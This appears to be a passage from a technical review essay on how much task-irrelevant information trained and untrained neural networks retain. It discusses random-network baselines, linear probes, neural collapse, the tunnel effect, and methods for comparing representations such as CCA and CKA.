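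$$\psi(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{\pi}(\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta).$$

The original had a plus sign before the last term. The sign matters because $\psi$ grows with the angle. With a plus, a random layer would pull inputs together more strongly when the angle between them is small. If pictures of the same class tend to lie at small angles to each other, an untrained network would then begin to separate the classes, hence the original paper's subtitle, "A Universal Classification Strategy?"

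The sign in the formula must be a minus, as we can check with an input $x$ of length 1 and its opposite, $-x$. Their squared distance is 4. For any number $a$, the ReLU of $a$ minus the ReLU of $-a$ is $a$, so the difference between the two outputs is $Mx$, whose squared length averages 1. The formula gives this value with a minus sign ($2-1=1$), but gives 3 with a plus sign.

With the sign corrected, the layer multiplies squared distances by roughly a half when the angle is small and by as little as a quarter when it is large. Inputs that were far apart therefore lose more of their separation, which does not help distinguish classes. In *Correction*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2020) accepted that the formula was wrong but maintained that the error affects only one claim in the original paper. Four years later, Ghorbel and colleagues still cited that claim as part of their explanation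 for why random networks can be reused.

The part of the theory that still holds is enough to explain most of their result. Giryes and colleagues' separate theorem about angles is correct, as Gulcu and Güngör confirm. It implies that a wide random layer shrinks the angles between inputs without changing their order, so pairs that start closer stay closer. Two inputs at a right angle end up about 71° apart after one layer and 60° apart after two. A deep random network brings all its inputs close together, so the small random errors of a finite layer matter more with depth.

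The theorems concern fully connected layers without pooling, the step in which many image networks summarise neighbouring positions by a single value. Giryes and colleagues left random convolutional filters to future work, and *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (2021) studies the convolutional case.

### Raw pixels are the missing control

If a random network keeps the order of the angles between its inputs, then the reference nearest by angle to a new picture in the network's last layer is usually also the nearest in the pixels. Applying the same rule directly to the pixels would then give much the same answers. An 80% score on MNIST should therefore be compared with the score of that rule on the pixels before any of it is credited to a network, trained or not, but Ghorbel and colleagues do not report the pixel score.

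Several of their datasets look easy to classify from raw pixels. In Olivetti, photographs of the same person share a black background. For another test, they collected photographs of nine celebrities and used an image generator to give the neutral ones different expressions, so a new picture may be an edited copy of a reference. For a third, they rendered artificial faces, again with several expressions for each. All four trained networks in the table above recognised the people in these last two sets 99 to 100% of the time. Even the MobileNet that managed only 49% on Olivetti did so, probably mostly because the pictures are easy to match.

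A pixel control would also be relevant to Ghorbel and colleagues' preferred explanation, that over-parameterised networks use their spare capacity to learn features their task doesn't need. They trained networks of different widths, from a quarter to two and a half times the standard, to recognise emotions. Wider networks generally gave better results for identity. For example, the plain convolutional network's score on CK+ rose by about 13% as its width increased to 1.25 times the standard, then levelled off.

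Spare capacity for learning would produce that curve, but random projection might too. Its error in distances falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the first extra units bring large gains and later ones bring small gains. Testing untrained networks of the same widths would help separate the two explanations. If their curve rises just as much, the extra width helps by preserving the input more accurately, and the gains are little evidence of what the trained networks learned.

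### Random convolutions can do more than copy

The theory so far suggests that untrained layers are at best harmless. Untrained convolutional layers may help, because applying the same filter everywhere and pooling the results builds in the useful assumption that a pattern in a picture means much the same thing wherever it appears.

*Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning* (Barak and Loewenstein, 2024) describes an experiment that happens to include something close to a pixel control. The experiment uses puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle shows five images of simple shapes. One property, such as the shapes' size or number, increases steadily from one image to the next, while other properties stay constant or vary at random. The solver must choose the next image from four options, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

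The network started each puzzle with fresh random weights. Its three convolutional layers and five fully connected layers reduced an image to a single number. Ten small training steps on the puzzle's five images adjusted the weights so that this number changed steadily along the sequence. The network then picked the option that best continued the sequence, and it was right 58% of the time on average.

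Barak and Loewenstein repeated this with different parts of the network held at their random starting values:

| Version of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All layers adjusted | 58% |
| Convolutional layers left random | 57% |
| Convolutional layers removed, so that the rest reads raw pixels | 48% |
| Fully connected layers left random | 34% |
| All convolutional and fully connected layers left random | 30% |

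Adjusting the convolutional layers contributed nothing measurable, but removing them cost 10 points. Some of the random filters' outputs happened to rise or fall with the property that mattered, and the training steps strengthened the connections from those outputs. A random convolutional layer therefore offered the later layers something that they could not get as easily from the pixels. (Removing layers also changes the network's depth and the number of inputs to the next layer, so part of the 10 points may have other causes.)

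The puzzle results also depended heavily on the reader. When every layer was frozen, accuracy was barely above guessing, although the convolutional outputs were just as informative as before. Hermann and Lampinen also used trained probes to decode colour, shape and texture from untrained networks. A fair baseline therefore needs the same reader, trained in the same way, on top of a network with random weights.

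### Comparisons with matched networks

A stricter comparison from brain research uses trained and untrained copies of one architecture. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) used a small convolutional network and brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. For each pair of images, he measured how much the network's responses differed and how much the brain's did, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of differences.

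The untrained network had a correlation of 0.053 with V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, compared with 0.022 for the network trained on CIFAR-10, though this advantage can disappear if the units are normalised differently. But the luminance of each image, a single number, reached 0.054. The untrained network therefore matched V1 no better than brightness did, which illustrates why baselines should include simple properties of the input. Leutenegger also calculated the pixel similarity of each pair of images to remove its contribution.

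Training did help in the lateral occipital complex, a later area that responds to objects. The trained network's correlation was 0.008 and the untrained network's was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.002 to 0.021. These correlations are very small and come from three people, and in another late area the data were too noisy to tell the networks apart. Still, the result is consistent with the CIFAR-100 scores in that training adds little information about low-level image properties and more about the kinds of object in the image.

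Othello-GPT is still the clearest case of a large gain from training, probably because you can't tell much about the state of a tile by comparing similar lists of moves. By contrast, much of what identifies a person in a photograph is already in the arrangement of light and dark.

Training on emotions may even make a network's features less useful for identifying people. When Ghorbel and colleagues trained their plain convolutional network to recognise emotions in CK+, the nearest-reference rule identified people from its hidden layer 33% of the time in one experiment and a little over 40% in another. The random network of the same type scored 67%. The experiments may have used different reference pictures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a drop is plausible, because training a network to give the same answer for every smiling face could make its features for those faces more alike.

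## What does training do to information the task does not need?

In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen probed the same architectures before and after training, using two sets of artificial images.

Each picture in the Trifeature set shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. The training sets had 3,430 pictures, with seven values of each feature and no correlation between features. Each picture in the Navon set shows a large letter built from small copies of a different letter. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture.

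Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name a single feature. The networks also had to handle unfamiliar values of the other features, so a network trained on colour might have to name the colour of a triangle without having seen a triangle before. Hermann and Lampinen then trained linear probes on the upper layers to identify every feature, including those unrelated to the labels.

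Some features were easy to decode before any training. The probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and from an untrained ResNet-50. In the Navon pictures, they decoded shape and texture correctly more than 60% of the time from the same AlexNet layer and about 25% of the time from ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

Training made the target feature easier for probes to decode, except where probes already scored perfectly on the untrained network. The irrelevant features became harder to decode, although probes still did better than chance. Probes decoded these features best from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and less well from the fully connected layers after it. The untrained network showed the same decline, so training can't be the only cause.

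These networks therefore already contained information the task didn't need before they were trained, and training removed some of it. Colour doesn't help a network name a Trifeature shape, but position does help with recognising objects, which is probably why it became easier to read in the later layers of Hong and colleagues' network.

### When two features give the same answer

Training can fail to make a feature easier for a probe to read even when the feature predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen made some training sets in which either of two features was enough to determine the label. In one such set, for example, every triangle was red. Training made colour much more readable than shape, and shape much more readable than texture, which matched their order in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, the less readable feature sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training,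 even though it predicted the label perfectly.

They also tried weaker correlations. One feature determined the label, and a second feature matched it with a probability that ranged from 0.1 (no correlation) to 0.9. Training generally made the second feature harder to read than in the untrained network, by about the same amount at most settings. It became slightly easier to read only at 0.9. If photographs behave the same way, the weak correlations in Song and Shmatikov's face data would have done little to make race more readable.

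One experiment tested how a feature's difficulty trades off against its reliability, using lists of 32 zeros and ones as inputs. The first half of each list contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract. The second half contained a hard feature, which depended on whether exactly one of two particular digits was a one and which no weighted sum can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied mostly on the easy feature even when that matched only 80% of the time.

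The probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it predicted nothing. They could read the hard feature only when the network was using it to predict the label, and a non-linear probe did only a little better. But the individual digits that the hard feature is computed from remained readable about 80% of the time. The hard feature's dependence on the task fits the Othello-GPT result, since keeping track of the board helps with that model's training objective. The information a network keeps without needing it is probably mostly information that was already easy to read from the input.

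### A small network in which surplus survives

A tiny linear network can illustrate how training leaves irrelevant information in place. It has no non-linear steps and its output weights stay fixed, so it is not a realistic model of AlexNet.

Suppose the network receives two independent numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and has to output $x_1$. Its $m$ hidden units hold the vector

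$$h = W_1x_1 + W_2x_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are lists of $m$ weights. The output is $v\cdot h$, where $v$ is another list of $m$ weights. Half the average squared error is

$$L = \tfrac12\,(v\cdot W_1-1)^2+\tfrac12\,(v\cdot W_2)^2.$$

There is no cross term because the inputs are independent. The gradient for the weights on the irrelevant input is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = v\,(v\cdot W_2).$$

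This gradient always points along $v$, so training can only change $W_2$ by multiples of $v$. It stops changing $W_2$ once $v\cdot W_2 = 0$, because $x_2$ then has no effect on the output. The parts of $W_2$ in the other $m-1$ directions keep their starting values.

For example, a network with two hidden units might have $v = (1, 0)$ and start with $W_1 = (0.6, -0.2)$ and $W_2 = (0.5, 0.8)$. The gradient for $W_2$ is $(0.5, 0)$, and training takes $W_2$ to $(0, 0.8)$ and $W_1$ to $(1, -0.2)$. The first unit then holds $x_1$ and the second holds $-0.2x_1+0.8x_2$. The network does its task perfectly, yet a linear probe can recover $x_2$ exactly by adding 0.2 times the first unit to the second and dividing by 0.8.

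Training can also partly suppress $x_2$ in this example. If every unit carried a little random noise, $x_2$ would be harder to read after training than before, because the sum of its squared weights has fallen from 0.89 to 0.64.

With one hidden unit, $W_2$ is a single number. If $v$ isn't zero, $v\cdot W_2$ is zero only when $W_2$ is zero. The hidden unit then contains no information about $x_2$, as in Mohamud and Brink's smallest model.

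A classifier with $K$ classes constrains more directions because it has more outputs. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between its $K$ output scores, so training can clear at most $K-1$ directions. Hermann and Lampinen gave AlexNet's fully connected layers only 29 units for the seven-class Trifeature tasks. By this reasoning, the output would constrain six directions and leave 23 free. They list the effect of layer width as an open question.

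The same network can illustrate the advantage of easy features. Suppose the target is a number $s$ and both inputs now carry it, with $x_1 = s$ and $x_2 = 3s$. The gradient on $W_2$ is three times as large as the gradient on $W_1$, and a change of the same size in $W_2$ has three times the effect on the output. The stronger input, $x_2$, therefore supplies nine-tenths of the response that training adds. This example doesn't explain why the weaker of two redundant features sometimes became less readable than before training.

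Weight decay, a common addition to training, pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. It would eventually remove the information the task does not need, but long after the network has learned the task. It adds $\lambda W_2$ to the gradient, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull, so the unused 0.8 in the example no longer stays constant. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.01$, that weight shrinks by 0.1% at every step, falling to 0.29 after 1,000 steps and 0.005 after 5,000. The 0.5 that interferes with the output is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps.

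Hermann and Lampinen trained all their image networks with weight decay, which may have caused some of the suppression they found. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size. In the usual implementation, Adam rescales the decay term too, so a weight with no other gradient shrinks by about 0.0003 per step however weak the decay is. At that rate, a weight of 0.8 would shrink to roughly zero in under 2,700 steps, and their training ran for about 4,900. With plain gradient descent, the same settings would have shrunk an unused weight by only about 0.015% over the whole of training. Few weights in a real network have no other gradient, so the true effect is probably somewhere between these extremes. Training the same networks without weight decay would show how much of the suppression it caused.

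### Does a larger network hold more surplus?

If spare directions preserve irrelevant information, wider networks should preserve more of it. Ghorbel and colleagues found some support for this, as their wider emotion networks were generally better for identifying people, but the gains varied greatly. MobileNet gained at most 6%, ResNet-9 gained about 2% on CK+ and 9% on the Olivetti portraits, and the transformer barely improved on CK+. The researchers suggest that ResNet-9 and the transformer were over-parameterised even at a quarter of the standard width. That could be true, but it is difficult to test because it could explain results that improve with width as well as results that don't.

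They also compressed the networks. For each one, they tried 14 widths between 0.1 and 0.75 times the standard width and chose the best compromise between size and performance on the original task. The next table shows the results for the nearest-reference rule on a hidden layer.

| Feature read | Network | Width kept | Accuracy on its own task | Accuracy for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (CK+) | Plain convolutional | 0.5 | 96.7% → 94.1% | 32.9% → 32.0% |
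| Person (CK+) | ResNet-9 | 0.1 | 93.7% → 93.5% | 29.3% → 29.4% |
| Person (CK+) | MobileNet | 0.45 | 93.9% → 91.5% | 17.6% → 16.3% |
| Person (Olivetti) | Plain convolutional | 0.5 | 96.7% → 94.1% | 56.4% → 52.3% |
| Person (Olivetti) | ResNet-9 | 0.1 | 93.7% → 93.5% | 47.9% → 35.9% |
| Person (Olivetti) | MobileNet | 0.45 | 93.9% → 91.5% | 7.6% → 6.6% |
| Viral or bacterial pneumonia | Plain convolutional | 0.1 | 77.6% → 76.4% | 78.7% → 75.9% |
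| Viral or bacterial pneumonia | ResNet-9 | 0.1 | 85.3% → 85.1% | 78.7% → 75.6% |
| Viral or bacterial pneumonia | MobileNet | 0.1 | 80.1% → 78.0% | 75.1% → 63.3% |

ResNet-9 is the most informative case. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its input width times its output width, so keeping a tenth of the width removes about 99% of the weights. The network still recognised emotions almost as well as before, so nearly all of those weights were unnecessary for the task. Identification dropped by 12 points on Olivetti and didn't drop at all on CK+, though it should have collapsed if those weights had been storing identity.

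Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that the emotion and identity tasks overlap on CK+, and that training on a small dataset leads networks to pick up fine details useful for both. This is plausible, and would mean that the emotion task needs some of the identity information. A less accurate random projection could explain the drop on Olivetti without any learned features, but it should have reduced the CK+ score too. Chance is another possibility. Two apparently separate ResNet-9 runs on the chest X-rays gave scores 16 points apart, so a 12-point change in one network is weak evidence for any explanation. As with the wider networks, there are no untrained controls to show whether the extra width holds learned features.

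### Very wide networks can learn without changing much

Extra width can reduce how much the hidden layers learn. In lazy training, a very wide network fits its data while its weights stay close to their random starting values. Each weight needs to move only slightly because so many contribute to the output.

When the linear network above has many hidden units, training can make its output correct while leaving the hidden layer almost as random as it was. Suppose the network has $m$ hidden units, every entry of $W_1$ and $W_2$ is drawn at random with variance 1, and every entry of $v$ is $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$, so that $v$ has length 1. $W_2$ then has a length of about $\sqrt m$, but the part that training has to remove has a typical length of only 1, and $W_1$ needs a change of similar size. The weights therefore move by roughly 10% of their length with 100 hidden units, and by roughly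 1% with 10,000.

A probe on a lazy network would find plenty of information the task does not need, but nearly as much in the untrained network. Training would also hardly make the target feature easier to decode. Hermann and Lampinen saw clear changes in both the target and the irrelevant features, so their networks were not training lazily.

Whether a network is lazy depends on the scale of its output weights as well as its width. If the entries of $v$ are $\pm 1/m$ instead, the output weights are so small that $W_1$ has to change by a length of about $\sqrt m$, which is as long as $W_1$ was initially. The hidden layer then learns a strong response to the target. $W_2$ still loses only one direction, so the irrelevant input survives in both cases.

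Even after very long training, how much a network resembles a random one can depend on the optimiser. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained networks for up to 4,000 passes through the data, long after the networks fitted it almost perfectly. In sufficiently wide convolutional networks trained with Adam, the first layer's representation ended up more similar to its random starting point than to its state at the best early stopping point. This differs from lazy training, in which the layer would have stayed close to both. The effect did not occur consistently with vision transformers or with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser that doesn't rescale the gradient for each weight.

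### Neural collapse in the last layer

Classifiers can also lose nearly all the information their task does not need, at least in the last hidden layer and for training images. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that when training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, the representations of all images in a class move towards a single point, the class average. They called this neural collapse.

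It has three other parts. The class averages spread out until they are equally far apart, with an angle $\theta$ between any two of them (measured from their common centre) given by

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

for $K$ classes. Two classes end up opposite each other, and ten end up about 96° apart. The output weights for each class line up with that class's average. Finally, the network's answer becomes the class with the nearest average.

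If a cat-or-dog classifier collapsed completely, every photograph of a dog would have the same last-layer representation, whether the dog was indoors or outdoors. A probe could recover the species from that representation, but nothing about the setting beyond what the species implies. Complete collapse is as close as an ordinary classifier gets to the minimal representation that Achille and Soatto described.

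The squared error in the linear example never forces such a collapse, because unused directions don't increase it. Weight decay penalizes them, and theorists have connected it to collapse in more realistic networks. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that wide networks trained with weight decay collapse. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to two of the most widely used architectures. In these, collapse is the best possible solution when the loss includes a suitable penalty, though training may not reach it.

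In practice, collapse is often incomplete. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) measures the effective rank of the variation within classes, which is roughly the number of directions in which images of one class still differ. Complete collapse would bring it to about zero. Ordinary cross-entropy training left it at 22.5 on one dataset and 96.4 on another. A contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, reduced it to 4.5 and 7.5 respectively. The choice of loss therefore greatly affects how much information the network can retain beyond what the task needs.

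The features of new images may not collapse even when those of the training images do. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a "failure of test collapse" in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. This matters for probing because experimenters usually test a probe on images the network did not train on. *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* finds that compression tends to be more prominent on the training set, and that common early-stopping rules often end training before compression begins. According to *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, inspection of feature layers doesn't support the idea that variation within a class disappears.

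A weaker version of collapse may better describe networks trained without labels. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), collapse requires variation to shrink only along the directions that matter for a decision. The linear example behaves the same way without weight decay, because training removes variation along the direction that affects the output and leaves the other directions unchanged.

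### The tunnel effect

Compression can begin well before the last layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (*The Tunnel Effect*, 2023) trained several kinds of over-parameterised network on small photographs and put a linear probe on every layer. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, the probe on layer 7 reached at least 95% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The later layers added little accuracy but made the representation much simpler. The researchers call the early layers the extractor and the later ones the tunnel.

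They then trained probes to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never trained on. In most of their experiments, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell through the later layers as information about the new classes became harder to read.

Numerical rank measures this simplification by counting the directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. In the tunnel, it fell to about the number of training classes within the first 75 training steps. That is far too early for slow weight decay, as in the linear example, to be the cause.

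The speed may partly come from the measure. A threshold of one thousandth in variance is about 3% in amplitude. If training quickly amplifies the directions that separate the classes, weaker directions can drop below the threshold without getting any weaker, and a probe might still read them. But the probes on the new classes did lose accuracy, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the tunnel's effect on readability.

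Masarczyk and colleagues conclude from little evidence that wider networks have longer tunnels. This would count against the idea that extra width preserves information the task does not need. The next table shows the layer where the tunnel starts in networks of three widths.

| Network | Quarter width | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
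| ResNet-18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 24 | 20 | 24 |

Doubling the standard width did not change the tunnel in three of the networks and shortened it in ResNet-34. Depth had a clearer effect in fully connected networks, where the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of the total number of layers, so adding layers only lengthened it. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) uses this redundancy by simplifying the final layers during training.

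The tunnel experiments test how well a network's layers support recognising new object classes, while Hermann and Lampinen's test features that vary independently within the training images, such as colour in Trifeature. A network that has lost the details needed to recognise new classes could still preserve brightness or colour. The tunnel results show that late layers become less useful for other tasks, so training probably removes unneeded information in general, but they don't measure the loss of individual features.

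### More varied training leaves more to reuse

Small photographs in ten classes are an easy training task, and the tunnel turned out to depend on that. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks with different architectures, image sizes and datasets, and fitted 8,604 linear probes. For each network and each new dataset, they compared the probe accuracy at the last hidden layer, $a_p$, with the accuracy at the best layer, $a_m$:

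$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

If $r$ is 100%, the later layers have lost nothing a probe could use. For 39 of the networks, the average $r$ over the new datasets was below 80%, which Harun and colleagues count as a strong tunnel. Another 13 had medium tunnels, 8 had weak ones, and 4 had practically none.

The number of training classes had the greatest effect on $r$. Image size also mattered. In one 17-layer network, the tunnel started at layer 9 with 32 by 32 pixel images and at layer 13 with 224 by 224 pixel images. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average retained accuracy from 64% to 78%. The ratio of weights to training images had only a small effect, contrary to the original explanation that over-parameterisation causes the tunnel. Harun and colleagues also tested widely used networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet and found a tunnel only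 in ResNet-50.

One explanation is that a network needs many features to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so fewer of them are unnecessary. A gender classifier has only two classes and could in principle discard almost everything. Some of the two-group networks that Kleinman and colleagues trained came close to doing this. We therefore can't assume that information that survives in a network trained on ImageNet would also survive in one trained to tell men from women.

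In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tested whether collapse itself makes features less reusable. They built networks in two parts, adding a training term that pushed representations apart in the first part and designing the second to encourage collapse. They then trained probes on each part to classify eight new image collections. In VGG17, the probes were wrong 42% of the time on the first part and 66% on the collapsed part.

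The gap is large, but the second part also comes later in the network and has fixed weights, so collapse is not the only difference between the two parts. It is fairer to compare the first part with the representation of an ordinarily trained network. Higher spread means less collapse.

| Network | Spread within classes, ordinary | Spread, collapse discouraged | Error on new collections, ordinary | Error, collapse discouraged |
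|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 49.5% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.47 | 5.77 | 52.7% | 52.6% |

Only VGG17 improved much. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the spread more than doubled but the error hardly changed. A further experiment makes it hard to attribute even VGG17's improvement to reduced collapse. In the main experiment, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan had replaced batch normalisation, a standard method for rescaling activations. When they kept it, the spread was 1.40 but the error rose to 52.0%. That network was less collapsed than the ordinary one but slightly worse on the new collections. Reducing collapse allows a network to keep other information, but it doesn't ensure that the information is useful or easy to read.

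Recent large models lose little information in their final layers, though the last layer is often not the best one to probe. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. The 15 vision models had 22 million to 7 billion weights. The researchers compared the usual output of the final layer with the outputs of all the other layers and with the intermediate results inside each layer.

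For vision models with 307 million weights, the best location beat the usual one by 1.7 to 4.4 points on average, depending on the model family. These gains are slightly overstated, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best location by its test accuracy. That location was often inside the final layer, at a stage where the vector is usually longer than the layer's output, so some of the gain may come from giving the probe a longer input. For language models, a good general choice was about 60% of the way through the network.

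The advantage of using a layer other than the final one grew as the new images became less like the training data. The best layer also moved earlier as CIFAR-10 images were more heavily corrupted. A mild tunnel would produce roughly this pattern. The family trained on labelled images gained the most, at 4.4 points, compared with 1.7 to 2.4 for the other three. Training on labels may therefore discard more information in the final layer than other kinds of training, although the families also differ in their training data and in other ways.

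## How is the overlap between two networks' features measured?

A probe tests for one property the experimenter picked in advance. To find out how much two networks have in common overall, researchers run the same images through both and calculate how similar their representations are at each layer.

Ghorbel and colleagues tried the most direct version of this. They trained ResNet-9 and MobileNet to recognise emotions, trained the same two architectures to recognise faces, and compared the feature maps that the two networks produced at the same layer. Their score was Pearson's correlation coefficient:

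$$r = \frac{\sum_i (X_i-\overline X)(Y_i-\overline Y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (X_i-\overline X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (Y_i-\overline Y)^2}}$$

$X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the values of the two feature maps at data point $i$, and $\overline X$ and $\overline Y$ are their averages. The coefficient is 1 if the two maps always rise and fall in proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises. The researchers found positive correlations and took them as preliminary support for the idea that a network trained on one task can extract features relevant to another.

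### Why same-numbered feature maps are a poor guide

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, does not change what the network computes.

Suppose network A has two units, whose values over four images are $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1,-1)$. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. All the averages are zero, so the numerator for the first pair of units is $1-1-1+1=0$. The second pair also gives 0. The score is therefore what we would expect from unrelated networks, even though the two networks have identical features.

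The score can also be misleadingly high. Suppose that a face fills half of the picture, and that one feature map in each network has a value of about 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere. Each map also has some finer variation, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the finer variation in one map is independent of that in the other. The variance of the face outline is 0.25 and the variance of the detail is 0.01, so

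$$r = \frac{0.25}{0.25+0.01} \approx 0.96.$$

Both maps detect where the face is, and neither needs to tell one person from another. Any information about expression in the emotion network, or about identity in the face network, would be in the maps' details, which don't contribute to the correlation.

We also need to know whether the two networks started from the same random weights. If they did, each unit had a correlation of exactly 1 with its same-numbered partner before training. A positive correlation after training could be left over from that shared start, especially in a wide network whose weights barely move. If they started from different weights, there is no reason for unit 7 in one network to correspond to unit 7 in the other. Ghorbel and colleagues don't say which they did, and they report no untrained control for this comparison.

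If the networks had independent starting weights, same-numbered units should correlate no more strongly, on average, than units with different numbers, which is simple to check. If they do correlate more strongly, the networks probably shared a starting point. Otherwise, the positive average comes from something that most of the maps have in common, such as a response to bright areas.

### Matching the units first

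Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, handled the ordering problem by searching for each unit's counterpart. They trained four copies of an AlexNet-based network on ImageNet, each starting from different random weights. All four classified just under 59% of the validation images correctly. For each layer, they calculated the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in another over the whole validation set. In convolutional layers, they treated each feature map as one unit and used its values at all positions.

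They paired the units in two ways. In one-to-one matching, every unit gets a different partner, and an algorithm chooses the pairs that maximize the sum of the correlations. In many-to-one matching, each unit in the first network is paired with the unit in the second that it correlates with most, even if that unit already has a partner. Either method finds the swap in the four-image example and gives a correlation of 1 for both units.

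In the first convolutional layer, the many-to-one correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pair to about 0.3 for the worst. The average was highest in that layer and lowest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers. Li, Yosinski and colleagues concluded that networks reliably learn some features but learn others only in some training runs. When they repeated the matching with mutual information, which can also detect non-linear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

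All four networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same task and images. Networks trained on different tasks will probably match less well, so a correlation of 0.5 between an emotion unit and an identity unit is hard to interpret until we know how strongly matched units in two emotion networks correlate.

Matching each unit with its most correlated partner also inflates the score. Over 100 images, the correlation between two unrelated units typically differs from zero by about 0.1. The fourth layer has 384 feature maps, and the largest of 384 such correlations would be about 0.3 by chance. Li, Yosinski and colleagues used enough images that this inflation hardly affects their results, but it would matter for a small set of faces.

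For most units, the two methods chose the same partner. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one method often chose a much worse match. Li, Yosinski and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to describe faces where another uses five. One-to-one matching would then pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one.

Two networks can also hold the same information without sharing any units. Suppose network A has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, and network B's units are their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. A linear probe would do equally well on either network, but no unit in B has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in A. This seems to happen in practice, since Li, Yosinski and colleagues found that networks often share small groups of dimensions but divide them among their units differently.

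### Comparing combinations of units

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of units instead of single units. It first finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the next best pair of sums, with the condition that they are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until one network has no dimensions left. A common summary is the average of the squared correlations:

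$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation of the $i$th pair and $p$ is the number of units in the narrower layer. This gives 1 for the network with sums and differences, as it does for any reversible linear mixing of the units.

That flexibility becomes a problem when there are few images. A list of values over four images has three free dimensions once its average is subtracted. A layer with three independent units can therefore reproduce any such list exactly as a weighted sum, even a list of random numbers, so CCA would find a perfect match between that layer and any other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove more generally that any score unaffected by reversible linear mixing gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as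 images.

With too few images, $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ can be high even for unrelated layers. For two unrelated layers with $p$ units each and $n$ images, its expected value is $p/(n-1)$. With 512 units and 1,000 images, that is 0.51. It takes about 10,000 images to bring it down to 0.05.

SVCCA, a method from 2017, reduces the number of dimensions before applying CCA. It keeps just enough of the top principal components, the directions with the most variance, to account for a fixed share of the total variance, such as 99%. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from 2018, keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of the representation.

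### Comparing how networks arrange the images

Centred kernel alignment, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images, without trying to match units or combinations of units. For each network, it takes the dot product of the representations of every pair of images, which is large and positive when the two images produce similar patterns. It then measures how well the two resulting tables of dot products agree.

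In the four-image example, network A represents the images as $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The dot product of the first image with itself is 2, and its dot products with the other three are 0, 0 and −2. Network B swaps the vectors for the second and third images, but all the dot products stay the same.

There is an equivalent formula that doesn't require the table of image pairs. Let $X$ be a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each of A's units, and let $Y$ be the same for B. After subtracting the average from every column, linear CKA is

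$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the swapped networks,

$$Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top X=Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

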